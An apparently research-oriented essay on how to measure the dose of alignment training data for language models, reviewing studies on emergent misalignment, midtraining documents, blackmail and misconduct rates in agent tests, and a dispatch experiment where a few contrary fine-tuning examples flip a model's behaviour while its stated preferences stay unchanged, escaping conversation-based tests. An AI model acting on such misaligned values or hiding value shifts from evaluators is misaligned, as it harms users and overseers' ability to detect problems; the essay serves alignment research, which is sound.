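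The last difference is not statistically significant. Documents clearly had a larger effect per example at first, but the experiment can't show that the format was responsible. To equalize trained tokens, the researchers would have had to either cut the documents to fewer than 100, at the average length their count implies, or increase the chats to about 69,000. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that they compared whole training pipelines and that differences in tokens, format and content prevent them from cleanly attributing the effect to one cause.

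The ratio of 27 is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives the sizes of the two datasets as 3 million and 188,000 tokens, with about 3,000 examples in each, and the ratio of those token counts is 16. The figure of 5.12 million equals 2,500 documents of exactly 2,048 tokens, so it may have been calculated as if every document filled a window of that size. Two passes through 2,500 documents of about 1,000 tokens would also give a total close to 5.12 million.

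The run on documents used 27 times the tokens, but that was not 27 times the training in every sense. If both runs used the same number of examples per batch and the same number of passes, they took about the same number of gradient steps. Each step on documents drew on far more text, which would make its direction less noisy and expose the model to more ideas. But because the loss is averaged, the step would not be 27 times larger.

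Length may have affected the test as well as the dose. A grader marked each answer on several points, such as whether it offered less harmful alternatives and whether it discussed trade-offs. A model trained on 74-token replies probably gives short answers, which have less room for alternatives and trade-offs. This could explain why its score rose from 40.4% to 51.7% after training on data unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the structure of their chats caused this rise but did not test this.

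The researchers tested whether leading questions explained the documents' advantage. Many of the chats began with questions that invited a compassionate answer, so the researchers reworded them neutrally and kept the answers. The documents still had a 7-point advantage. This makes the wording an unlikely explanation, but the difference in length could still be one because the answers stayed the same. Their comparison with documents on urban density, from the same pipeline, is better evidence that the content matters.

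### Reply length and rapid realignment

Length caused a more surprising result in *An Emergent Mirage*, a study of emergent misalignment in which Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model moves between good and bad conduct. They took 6,000 questions paired with risky financial advice and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, either bad-good-bad or good-bad-good. During each phase they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the coherent replies that a grader rated as badly misaligned.

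The first phase of bad advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. In the next phase, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment. More surprisingly, the model then stayed aligned through another full phase of bad advice. It looked as if a little good data had made it resistant to bad advice.

The safe and risky datasets were equal in questions and examples but not in trained tokens, because the safe answers were much longer. When the researchers made each safe answer roughly as long as its risky counterpart, the realigned model became misaligned again in the third phase. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

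The resistance to renewed misalignment is the finding that most clearly depended on length. Rao and colleagues stress that after this correction, a second round of bad advice could succeed. They also write in their summary that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but their results don't fully support this, since they describe the model in a caption as realigning soon after the change in length. They used one model for these experiments and give no average lengths, so it is hard to say how large a mismatch is needed.

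The cause is also unclear. Long safe answers may have been a larger dose in tokens. Two other explanations would involve more than dose. The model may have learned a long, careful style that the short risky answers did not undo, or the longer answers may have contained more reasons and warnings than the shorter versions.

### How to control for length

Researchers already match good and bad data in ways other than length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collected 41 datasets reported to cause emergent misalignment, and 30 of them have good and bad answers to the same prompts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used 4,100 training examples in every condition and changed only the answers. Even with these precautions, a good answer can be three times as long as a bad one to the same question.

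The simplest remedy is to ask the generator for answers of a given length and reject those that miss it by more than, for example, 10%. Matching only the average length isn't enough, because a few very long answers can dominate a token-averaged loss. Teams can also select pairs of similar length from existing data, but this may leave an unusual set of scenarios, such as those where a safe answer needs little explanation.

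Trimming existing answers takes less work but is riskier. Cutting them off at a fixed number of tokens can remove the refusal or the warning. Asking a model to shorten them avoids broken sentences but still changes the content. Raters should compare a sample of the short versions with the originals to check that the decision and its main reason are the same.

Reweighting the examples leaves their text unchanged. Dividing each example's loss by its length gives a 900-token answer and a 100-token answer equal influence on the gradient, but it doesn't equalise the information in them, and the model may still learn to write at the length it sees. Running the experiment once with a per-token average and once with a per-example average is a useful check on whether the conclusion depends on the unit.

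With enough runs, a team can treat length as a covariate, a variable that the analysis estimates alongside the dose:

Response = a + b × log(number of examples) + c × log(mean reply length)

Here b measures the effect of more examples at the same length, and c measures the effect of longer replies at the same number of examples. This works only if the number of examples and their length vary independently. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's comparison, all the long texts were documents and all the short ones were chats, so no formula could separate length from format. Adding documents of 74 tokens and chats with replies of 1,000 tokens would make it possible to separate them.

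A team with one dataset can test the effect of conversation length by splitting the data into short and long halves and training on each. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) split data by other surface features, including sentence complexity and the density of formal markers, to test whether they explained why some reasoning data made models misaligned. For those two features, the misalignment rate differed by 3 to 7 points between the halves, while the gap between the harmful data and the control data was 24 to 28 points in every split. If the difference between short and long halves were also small compared with the effect of the values being taught, length would be unlikely to explain that effect.

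A serious objection to separating length from dose is that answers are often longer because they say more, for instance by giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results from answers that reasoned openly about ethics than from answers that only showed good conduct, and the reasoning presumably added trained tokens. Cutting the answers to equal length would remove the reasoning the researchers were testing.

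A third dataset can separate the effect of length from the effect of the reasons. Suppose a team trains one model on 60-token refusals, another on 180-token refusals with reasons, and a third on 180-token refusals that use the extra space for details of the task. If the models' misconduct rates are 15%, 3% and 12%, length accounts for about 3 points of the improvement and the reasons for the other 9. If the third model does as well as the second, the reasons probably didn't cause the improvement.

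## Compare doses given at different training stages

Researchers add value data in pretraining, midtraining or fine-tuning, and the same dose can have very different effects at different stages. In one experiment, 164 short chats in fine-tuning had a stronger effect than 190 million tokens of midtraining documents. In another, half a billion tokens at the end of a model's pretraining changed its behaviour more than 5.5 billion spread over the whole run. The table lists the main experiments, with each dose in every unit the researchers reported. A dash means they gave no figure. The studies used different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable.

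| Study and data | Stage | Tokens | Documents or episodes | Scenarios | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | Pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | About 7.5 million | 2,671 | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% |
| Tice and colleagues, late | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | – | Up to 2,671 | 45% to 6% |
| Tice and colleagues, last | A final 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | – | Up to 2,671 | 45% to 1% |
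| OpenAI | Midtraining | About 340 million | 230,000 | Up to 2,671 | Clear effect close to the training data, none consistently elsewhere |
| Li and colleagues | Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 41 million in midtraining | 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning samples | – | Same result with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data |
| Kutasov and colleagues, staged dilemmas | Fine-tuning | About 30 million | About 10,000 | – | Misconduct fell from 22% to 15%, or to 3% with better replies |
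| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | Fine-tuning | 3 million | – | – | 22% to about 1% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Midtraining | 300 million | – | – | Risky advice at 21% instead of 49% after harmful fine-tuning |
| Baines and colleagues, charter | Midtraining | 190 million, 47.5 million distinct | 47,633 | – | Rule-following at 90% instead of 37% |
| Baines and colleagues, conflict | Fine-tuning | 45,000 to 180,000 | 164 | – | Rule-following fell from 90% to 13% |

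### The same documents, earlier or later

Tice and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training stages. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Their synthetic documents include research papers, news articles and film plots. In each document, an AI faces one of the test scenarios, chooses an action and explains why. The AI's choices are aligned in one set of documents and misaligned in another.

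The researchers tried three placements for the documents, making them 1% of the data throughout, 1% of the midtraining data only, or half of an extra billion tokens after midtraining. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions the documents were based on, both as a base model, before any fine-tuning, and after post-training on ordinary chats and preference pairs.

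| Placement | Value tokens | Aligned documents, base | Aligned, after post-training | Misaligned documents, base | Misaligned, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

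In the base models, later documents had a larger effect in both directions, even with an eleventh of the tokens. Post-training changed the ranking of the models trained on aligned documents. Misaligned choices rose by 4 points in the model that saw these documents throughout training, by 18 in the midtraining-only model and by 14 in the last model. The effect of early data may therefore last longer. But the model with the smallest rise also had 11 times the dose, and no run spread 0.5 billion tokens over all of training, so we can't tell whether the smaller rise came from the timing or the amount.

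The two late placements used the same documents, number of tokens and peak learning rate. In midtraining, the documents were spread over about 12,000 gradient steps, with about 42,000 value tokens per step. In the final stage, they filled half of every batch for about 240 steps, and no other pretraining text followed. The final stage's stronger effect could come from the higher share of value documents in each batch or from being last. Moving the 240-step stage before midtraining would help separate these explanations.

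More surprisingly, the model that trained on 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents ended up better behaved after post-training than the model that trained on none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target. They trained each model only once, so the result needs repeating, but it also held on 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents. If the effect is real, a dose can help or harm depending on the training stage at which it's given.

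In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data entered training. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety data from the start or after 20% or 60% of the run. Until then, the models saw only harmless text. The safety data included chats in which an assistant refuses harmful requests and harmful passages rewritten with warnings. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started on this data at 20% or 60% were the safest, but with a search method that drops continuations likely to be harmful, starting at 0% was best.

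A later start also meant a smaller dose. A model that started at 60% had half as much training on the new mixture as one that started at 20%. The experiment therefore can't give a dose-response curve, but it shows that the best schedule depends on how people will run the model.

### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

Midtraining documents can also act indirectly, by changing what a model learns from later chats. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that attribute certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attribute them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats in which the assistant expresses those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more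 pro-American positions on politics and culture.

In the test where a model runs a company's email, training on documents about good conduct and then fine-tuning reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on chats with written-out reasoning, without the documents, left it at 48% and 14%.

With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data for a similar result. Qwen3 needed 60 times less if the chats contained no reasoning and 10 times less if they contained reasoning. These ratios are the closest thing in the literature to a conversion rate between doses at different stages, but they come from a single training seed.

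Kutasov and colleagues compared formats by turning documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, into chats with the same content. The documents taught the model the constitution's contents better than the chats did, but the two formats performed much more similarly on open questions about the model's values. How well a document works relative to a chat therefore depends on whether the test measures knowledge or behaviour.

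In a larger experiment, training on constitution documents and stories about admirable AIs reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the gains from constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning on harmful requests, and that the model continued to improve.

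The experiments with a "quarantine" token suggest that a midtraining dose can require a lot of data compared with the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens of documents, plus 300 million tokens of replay data, to confine bad conduct to a marked context. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on 18,447 chats with risky advice in that context. Outside that context, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

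The researchers also tested a method that required far fewer resources. They put an instruction to give harmful advice, in one of 64 wordings, before each fine-tuning chat and removed it for the test. This reduced risky advice more than the documents did and had a comparable effect on the broader tests. The documents' benefits did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

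### The ship-dispatch experiment

Baines and colleagues tested whether the effect of a large midtraining dose would last through a small amount of contrary fine-tuning. In their fictional shipping world, an AI dispatcher assigns each voyage to a crew under a charter. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules settle ties. The charter never mentions price. The rival motive, profit, means choosing the cheapest crew.

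The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, some on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and some on ordinary text only. They then trained every model on 100 million tokens of general chat and on the 8,192 neutral examples, which fit both motives and so teach only the task. Finally, they tested the models on voyages where the two motives favour different crews.

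The documents shaped the motive. After 190 million tokens, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of decisions when trained on charter documents, compared with 37% when trained on ordinary text. When trained on profit documents, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Replacing 164 of the neutral examples with ones that favour profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. The model could still explain the charter, and it said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before, so a test based on conversation would have missed the change.

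The reverse test was less one-sided. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and followed the charter 38% of the time, while the model trained on ordinary text followed the charter 77% of the time. The profit documents therefore made the model considerably more resistant to the examples, but the study found no other case of such resistance.

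Raising the dose of charter documents did little to protect the model. The table shows the percentage of decisions that followed the charter.

| Model | Tokens presented | Charter documents, neutral examples | Ordinary text, neutral examples | Charter documents, 164 profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18 | 21 | 7 |
| | 5 million | 39 | 29 | 7 |
| | 19 million | 49 | 18 | 9 |
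| | 50 million | 65 | 22 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48 | 40 | 5 |
| | 19 million | 46 | 32 | 6 |
| | 50 million | 62 | 26 | 8 |
| | 190 million | 75 | 43 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million | 84 | 53 | 15 |
| | 190 million | 90 | 37 | 13 |
| | 1 billion | 89 | – | 17 |

With neutral examples, the dose mattered a lot for the two Gemma models. For GLM-4.5-Air, the effect had levelled off by 190 million tokens, if not earlier, though its 20-million-token run used a slightly different recipe. With profit examples, every curve is nearly flat, and multiplying the dose by 50 for GLM-4.5-Air added only two points. The models trained on ordinary text vary by up to 17 points within a family, even though they had no charter documents. Since each figure comes from one training run, differences of a few points mean little.

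The result is less surprising than the 2% share makes it look. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they did not favour the charter. Every example that distinguished the motives favoured profit. This resembles training on a trigger phrase, where unrelated data hardly dilutes what the model learns. If the training program shuffled the examples, about 240 of its 512 gradient steps would have included at least one that favoured profit.

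Baines and colleagues also changed the content of the documents while keeping the number of tokens the same. About half of the charter documents normally contain worked examples, in which a dispatcher applies the rules to named crews. For Gemma 3 12B at 50 million tokens, the researchers replaced these examples with descriptions of the practice. After neutral fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% for the usual documents and 22% for ordinary text. The descriptions gave about a third of the usual gain over ordinary text. In the table above, 5 million tokens of the usual mixture gave 39%, so removing the worked examples had roughly the same effect as cutting the dose to a tenth.

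Worked examples also helped with rules that fine-tuning didn't cover. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but two of the charter's seven rules never affected the choice. The charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to those two rules from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when descriptions replaced the worked examples for those two rules.

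### What an exchange rate would mean

An exchange rate between stages is the ratio of two doses that produce the same response, so it depends on the units in which the doses are measured. The dispatch results contain one pair of doses with nearly the same response. Gemma 3 12B reached 65% charter-following after training on 50 million tokens of charter documents with neutral fine-tuning. It reached the same percentage after training on ordinary text followed by 164 charter examples.

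| Unit | Midtraining dose | Fine-tuning dose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct documents or episodes | About 12,500 | 164 | 76 |
| Tokens seen | 50 million | 98,000 to 394,000 | 130 to 510 |
| Trained tokens | 50 million | 2,000 to 7,900 | 6,300 to 25,000 |

The ranges follow from the example lengths, reply share and two passes given earlier. One fine-tuning example was thus equivalent to 76 documents, and one trained fine-tuning token was equivalent to thousands of midtraining tokens.

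This rate doesn't hold even for the other models in the study. For Gemma 3 27B, 190 million tokens of documents gave 75%, less than the 85% from 164 examples. For GLM-4.5-Air, the same documents gave 90%, more than the 77% from the examples.

Li and colleagues' results imply that it takes far fewer document tokens to replace one sample than the roughly 305,000 per example in the dispatch experiment. If 1,250 samples with midtraining match 50,000 without it, 41 million tokens of documents replace 48,750 samples, or about 840 tokens per sample. With the tenfold ratio for Qwen3, the figure is about 3,600 tokens per sample.

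An exchange rate also assumes that one kind of data can substitute for the other, but results for Gemma 3 12B don't fit that assumption. With 50 million tokens of charter documents and fine-tuning on 164 profit examples, the model followed the charter 9% of the time, almost the same as the 8% without the documents. If the two kinds of data were substitutes, these amounts would have roughly cancelled out, and the rate would have been about 22%, as it is with neither. The documents raised the rate by 43 points when fine-tuning was neutral, but by only one point when it used the profit examples.

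Baines and colleagues give a formula for whether two stages add up or depend on each other. If T is the measured response, the interaction is:

Interaction = T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

If the interaction is zero, each stage adds the same amount with or without the other. A positive interaction means the documents make fine-tuning more effective. The researchers repeated the cheese experiment on six models with two values each. The interaction was clearly positive in six of 12 cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. In Llama, it was 16 points for pro-American values and −4 for affordability. Whether the two stages reinforce each other can therefore depend on the value being taught, even within one model.

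No single rate converts doses between training stages, partly because documents and chats teach knowledge and behaviour to different degrees. Order also matters, because later training can undo earlier training. In the animal-welfare experiment, for example, the documents' advantage over chats disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples.

The learning rate often changes between stages too. Baines and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.00001 in midtraining, where they updated all the weights, and 0.0001 in the dispatch fine-tuning, where they trained only a small set of added weights. These rates aren't directly comparable because they apply to different weights. But a token in a batch of 32 short chats can change a model more than one in a batch of 262,144 tokens.

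The effect of a token also depends on how closely the training data resembles the test, but closer data isn't always more effective. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kind AIs, and 346 million tokens of other stories about a virtuous character. Each improved test scores much less than half a billion tokens of documents about the test scenarios. In contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that advice chats were 28 times more efficient than chats resembling the test, and also led to better results on a broader assessment of conduct.

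A team can still measure a local exchange rate between documents and chats by holding everything else fixed and finding the dose of each that gives the same score. That rate would help the team decide whether to buy more documents or more chats for one model, but the team would have to measure it again for a different model, value or fine-tuning recipe.

### The disagreement over midtraining

Researchers disagree on whether midtraining documents reliably give a model good values. The strongest evidence that they do is that their effects can outlast a lot of later training. Tice and colleagues still found a large benefit after about 4 billion tokens of chat and preference training, and a further 729 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice data did not remove it. Kutasov and colleagues report that documents, good chats and varied reinforcement learning each add to the others' effects.

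The main counterexample is an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on documents from Tice and colleagues' collection, then applied reasoning training with no safety data. On the original multiple-choice questions, the aligned documents helped and the misaligned ones hurt, though both effects were smaller than in the original study. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of seven chat tests, and on one of the other two, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better. On tests with tools and tasks, neither model's average score differed significantly from the other's or from that of a model trained without these documents.

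The dose may have been too small, as OpenAI acknowledges, or it may have come too late in training. A low dose alone wouldn't explain why aligned and misaligned documents often had the same effect. On the chat tests, models trained on either kind did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the relevant dose would be the total amount of text about AI alignment, whether it describes aligned or misaligned behavior.

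The studies by OpenAI and by Kutasov and colleagues both tested model behaviour after reinforcement learning, so their results are harder to reconcile than the others. The first used documents containing fictional cases about various AIs, and its later training covered maths and coding. The second used documents explaining the model's own intended character, and its later training covered harmful requests. Either difference could matter, and no published experiment separates their effects.

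The fall from 90% to 13% in the dispatch results is weaker evidence against midtraining in general than it appears. The task is simple, most conditions had one training run, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods. However, when they checked for obvious flaws in the experiment, neither more varied replies nor replies in which the assistant speaks as a dispatcher changed the results much. They also found the same effect with a fictional programming language, where models used the rules missing from fine-tuning less as fine-tuning went on.

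Their repeat of Li and colleagues' email experiment supports parts of both positions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 10,000 examples and replaced a growing share of the good answers with bad ones. With no bad answers, the model trained on documents misbehaved 6% of the time. With 2% bad answers, it misbehaved 31% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents. With 20%, the rate reached 67%, the same as for the original model before any training. The documents reduced misconduct at every dose, but about 200 bad answers were still enough to raise the rate fivefold.

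The original paper showed a much flatter curve. Baines and colleagues point out that this curve started at about 50% misconduct with no bad answers, while the same paper elsewhere reported 5% for that condition, close to their own 6%. A curve that starts at 50% can rise only a little before it reaches the untrained model's rate, so it can make a model look resistant to bad data when it isn't.

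## Run the sweep and fit the curve

An ordinary sweep trains models on increasingly large samples of one dataset. Token and document counts rise together, often along with the number of scenarios, so the results fit several units equally well. To find out which unit predicts the response, a team has to vary separately the factors that determine the token count: scenarios (S), tellings per scenario (m), tokens per telling (L) and epochs (e). A factorial design does this by testing every combination of the chosen values.

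### Eight datasets

With two values each for scenarios, tellings and length, there are eight combinations.

| Scenarios | Tellings per scenario | Tokens per telling | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 million |
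| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 10,000 | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 million |

Two datasets have 500,000 tokens and two have 2 million. In each pair, one dataset tells 100 scenarios ten times and the other tells 1,000 scenarios once. These four are the only datasets with 1,000 documents. If tokens or documents are the right unit, both datasets in a pair should produce the same response. If scenarios are the right unit, the dataset with 1,000 scenarios should do better. Comparing short tellings with long ones then shows whether the unit should be tokens or documents. Length has to be varied separately because a difference in reply length was enough to create apparent resistance to bad advice in Rao and colleagues' experiment.

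A factorial design also uses training runs efficiently, as *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) explains. With three runs per dataset, the team trains 24 models and uses all of them to estimate each effect. It estimates the effect of scenarios by comparing 12 runs with the other 12, and does the same for tellings. If the team instead changed one factor at a time, dividing 24 runs among a baseline and three variations, it could compare only six runs with six others for each effect.

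Epochs can be a fourth factor, with values of one and four. That makes 16 combinations, ranging from 50,000 to 80 million tokens seen. Four is convenient because the long tellings are four times the length of the short ones. Training on a 500-token story four times then takes as many tokens as training on a 2,000-token story once, so the design can compare repetition with length directly.

### Hold everything else constant

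If a team trained on each dataset, the largest would give 400 times as many gradient steps as the smallest. Any difference between the resulting models could then come from the extra steps. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) shows how hard this is to correct afterwards. It compares two sets of training answers that a model wrote, one with the help of worked solutions and one without. The first set had shorter answers, so six passes through it gave 44% fewer tokens. Ten passes brought the totals within 6.6% of each other, but the extra passes also added replay data, updates and learning-rate cycles. The paper concludes that the comparison isolates "no single dose quantity".

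The team can fix this by filling every run up to the same total with neutral text. For the 16 combinations, the total could be 160 million tokens, so that value text makes up half of the largest run and 0.03% of the smallest. With 100,000 tokens per batch, every run takes 1,600 steps and follows the same learning-rate schedule. The team should scatter the value documents, including any repeats, throughout each run. At a fixed total, though, the share of value text rises with its amount, and only the share-against-count design described earlier can separate their effects.

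Neutral text can change a model too. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements about capital cities and compared them with models trained on true ones. The two datasets matched in number of rows, wording templates, order and random seed. On a broad knowledge test, the model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original model, but only 0.31 points below the model trained on true capitals. Nearly all of the drop came from the extra training, but without the matched control it would have looked like an effect of the false statements.

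In a values sweep, the equivalent control is a run with no value documents and a full 160 million tokens of neutral text. A stricter version uses neutral counterparts of the value documents, such as a story in which the charity's figure is correct and the assistant has nothing to decide.

The smaller datasets should be subsets of the larger ones, so that the 100 scenarios are among the 1,000 and the single telling is one of the ten. Otherwise a small dataset might do badly because it happened to contain weaker scenarios. But each replicate needs its own nested series, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular set of 100 scenarios.

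Overlap between the training and test scenarios would be especially harmful here because a training set of 1,000 scenarios is more likely to include a test scenario than a set of 100. The overlap would therefore make scenarios look like a better unit of dose than they are.

### Count training runs, not answers

A sweep can produce thousands of test answers from a handful of models, and treating those answers as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Reynolds describes the same mistake in animal research. If all four mice in one cage get drug A and all four in another get drug B, the experiment has two experimental units, because the researcher assigned the drugs to cages. Analysing the mice as eight independent units is called pseudo-replication. In a sweep, the researcher assigns a dose to a training run, so the run is the experimental unit and the answers are repeated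 measurements of it.

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment shows how much this can matter. They trained a model on Facebook posts that blamed Australian bushfires on arsonists, then asked for 12 accounts of the fires from each of three runs with different seeds. In 5, 2 and 8 of the 12 answers, the model stated that police had arrested people for arson, for a total of 15 out of 36, or 42%. The usual formula for 36 independent answers gives a standard error of 8 percentage points, but the spread between the three runs gives 14. The false posts probably had an effect, since no run with corrected or neutral text made the claim more than once, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

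*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with different seeds, which changed only the data order and the starting values of the added weights. Scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest. Chance can even produce a convincing curve of improvement with more data. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), one seed's error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, but when the researchers trained three new models at each size, the average error rate stayed between 3.97% and 4.07%.

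Suppose that, in a values sweep, the true rates of models trained at the same dose have a standard deviation of 7 points. If k is the number of runs at a dose and n is the number of independent answers from each, the standard error of the average is:

Standard error = √(run variance / k + answer variance / (k × n))

With one training run, 1,000 answers and a rate near 50%, the standard error is 7.2 points. Collecting 10,000 answers from the same model reduces it only to 7.0. Training two more models and collecting 1,000 answers from each reduces it to 4.1.

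The simplest way to account for this is to give each run a single score and fit the curve to those scores. A team that estimates uncertainty by resampling should resample whole runs.

### The coefficient test

With results from the factorial design, a team can fit this regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b_S × log S + b_m × log m + b_L × log L + b_e × log e

p is how often the model makes the choice that the training data favours. The left side is the log-odds of that choice, which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%. Using log-odds keeps predicted values of p between 0% and 100%. The right side uses base-10 logarithms, so each coefficient is the change in log-odds for a tenfold increase in its factor.

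The logarithm of the tokens seen is the sum of the four logarithms on the right, so if the response depends only on tokens, all four coefficients must be equal. Each of the other units implies its own pattern of coefficients, where b is the same positive number throughout a row.

| If the right unit is | Scenarios (S) | Tellings (m) | Length (L) | Epochs (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen | b | b | b | b |
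| Distinct tokens | b | b | b | 0 |
| Documents seen | b | b | 0 | b |
| Distinct documents | b | b | 0 | 0 |
| Scenarios | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some published laws assume from the start that the number of examples and their length have equal effects. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* does this by giving a dataset's token total a single exponent. Its own results don't quite fit that assumption. At about 11,560 tokens, accuracy was 0.278 with 171 longer examples and 0.294 with 455 shorter ones. The exponent also changed with how the researchers picked the examples. By fitting separate exponents for number and length, they could have tested whether the effects are equal.

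Suppose the eight datasets, each read once, give these invented rates of the favoured choice, averaged over three runs.

| | 500 tokens per telling | 2,000 tokens per telling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, 1 telling | 30% | 32% |
| 100 scenarios, 10 tellings | 37% | 36% |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 telling | 54% | 53% |
| 1,000 scenarios, 10 tellings | 60% | 63% |

The middle two rows contain the four datasets with 1,000 documents. At either length, spreading those documents over 1,000 scenarios instead of 100 adds 17 points with no increase in tokens.

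Because the design is balanced, we can calculate the coefficients by hand. The average log-odds is −0.68 for the four datasets with 100 scenarios and 0.30 for the four with 1,000. The difference is 0.98, which is also the coefficient, because the number of scenarios rose tenfold and log₁₀ 10 is 1. The same calculation for tellings gives 0.29. For length, the difference is 0.034. Length rose only fourfold, so we divide by log₁₀ 4, or 0.602, and get 0.06.

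We need to know how uncertain these figures are to judge them. Suppose the log-odds vary between runs on the same dataset with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 6 percentage points near 50%.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.98 | 0.77 to 1.19 |
| Tellings | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Length | 0.06 | −0.30 to 0.41 |

The coefficient for scenarios is clearly larger than the one for length, which rules out tokens as the unit of dose, and clearly larger than the one for tellings, which rules out documents. Scenarios come closest, but tellings also seem to have some effect. Dividing the coefficient for tellings by the one for scenarios (0.29 / 0.98) gives about 0.3, so a better measure of dose for this model and test would be S × m^0.3. On that scale, telling each scenario ten times instead of once increases the dose about as much as doubling the number of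 scenarios.

The effect of length is less certain. Its interval includes both zero and 0.29, so a longer telling might not help at all, or it might help as much as an extra one. A coefficient that isn't significantly different from zero is evidence for zero only if its interval is also narrow. Using lengths of 300 and 3,000 tokens would make this interval 40% narrower with the same number of runs.

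If the team also trains on each dataset for four epochs, it can estimate the last coefficient in the same way. Suppose the average log-odds is 0.12 higher after four epochs than after one. The coefficient is then 0.12 / 0.602, or 0.20, and training for four epochs instead of one has about the same effect as adding a third more scenarios.

### Why an ordinary sweep can't choose

If the team had trained only on the smallest and largest of the eight datasets, they would have had two points to fit. Between them, the favoured choice rises from 30% to 63%, while tokens rise 400-fold, documents 100-fold and scenarios tenfold. A curve in any of these units can pass exactly through both points, but the three curves give different predictions for a new dataset, such as 1,000 scenarios told once in 500 tokens each.

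| Unit of the fitted curve | Increase in log-odds per tenfold dose | Prediction for the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.53 | 42% |
| Documents | 0.69 | 46% |
| Scenarios | 1.38 | 63% |

The rate in the full design was 54%, so all three predictions are wrong. Adding doses between the two extremes wouldn't help a regression separate the effects of scenarios, tellings and length if all three kept rising in the same proportions, because their logarithms would lie on one straight line.

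An ordinary sweep still measures the shape of the curve well. If tellings per scenario, document length and epochs stay fixed, tokens and documents are both proportional to the number of scenarios, so changing the unit shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic dose axis without changing its shape.

### Three shapes for the curve

Two levels per factor are enough to choose a unit, but not to tell a straight line from a curve. Reynolds recommends two levels for screening many factors, and three or more for finding an optimum or a nonlinear relationship. So after choosing a unit, the team needs a second sweep with more doses (D). The team will usually fit the response (R) with one of three formulas.

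Log-linear: R = a + b × log D

Hill: R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) × D^h / (D^h + D₅₀^h)

Threshold: R = R₀ up to a dose D_t, and R₀ + b × log(D / D_t) above it

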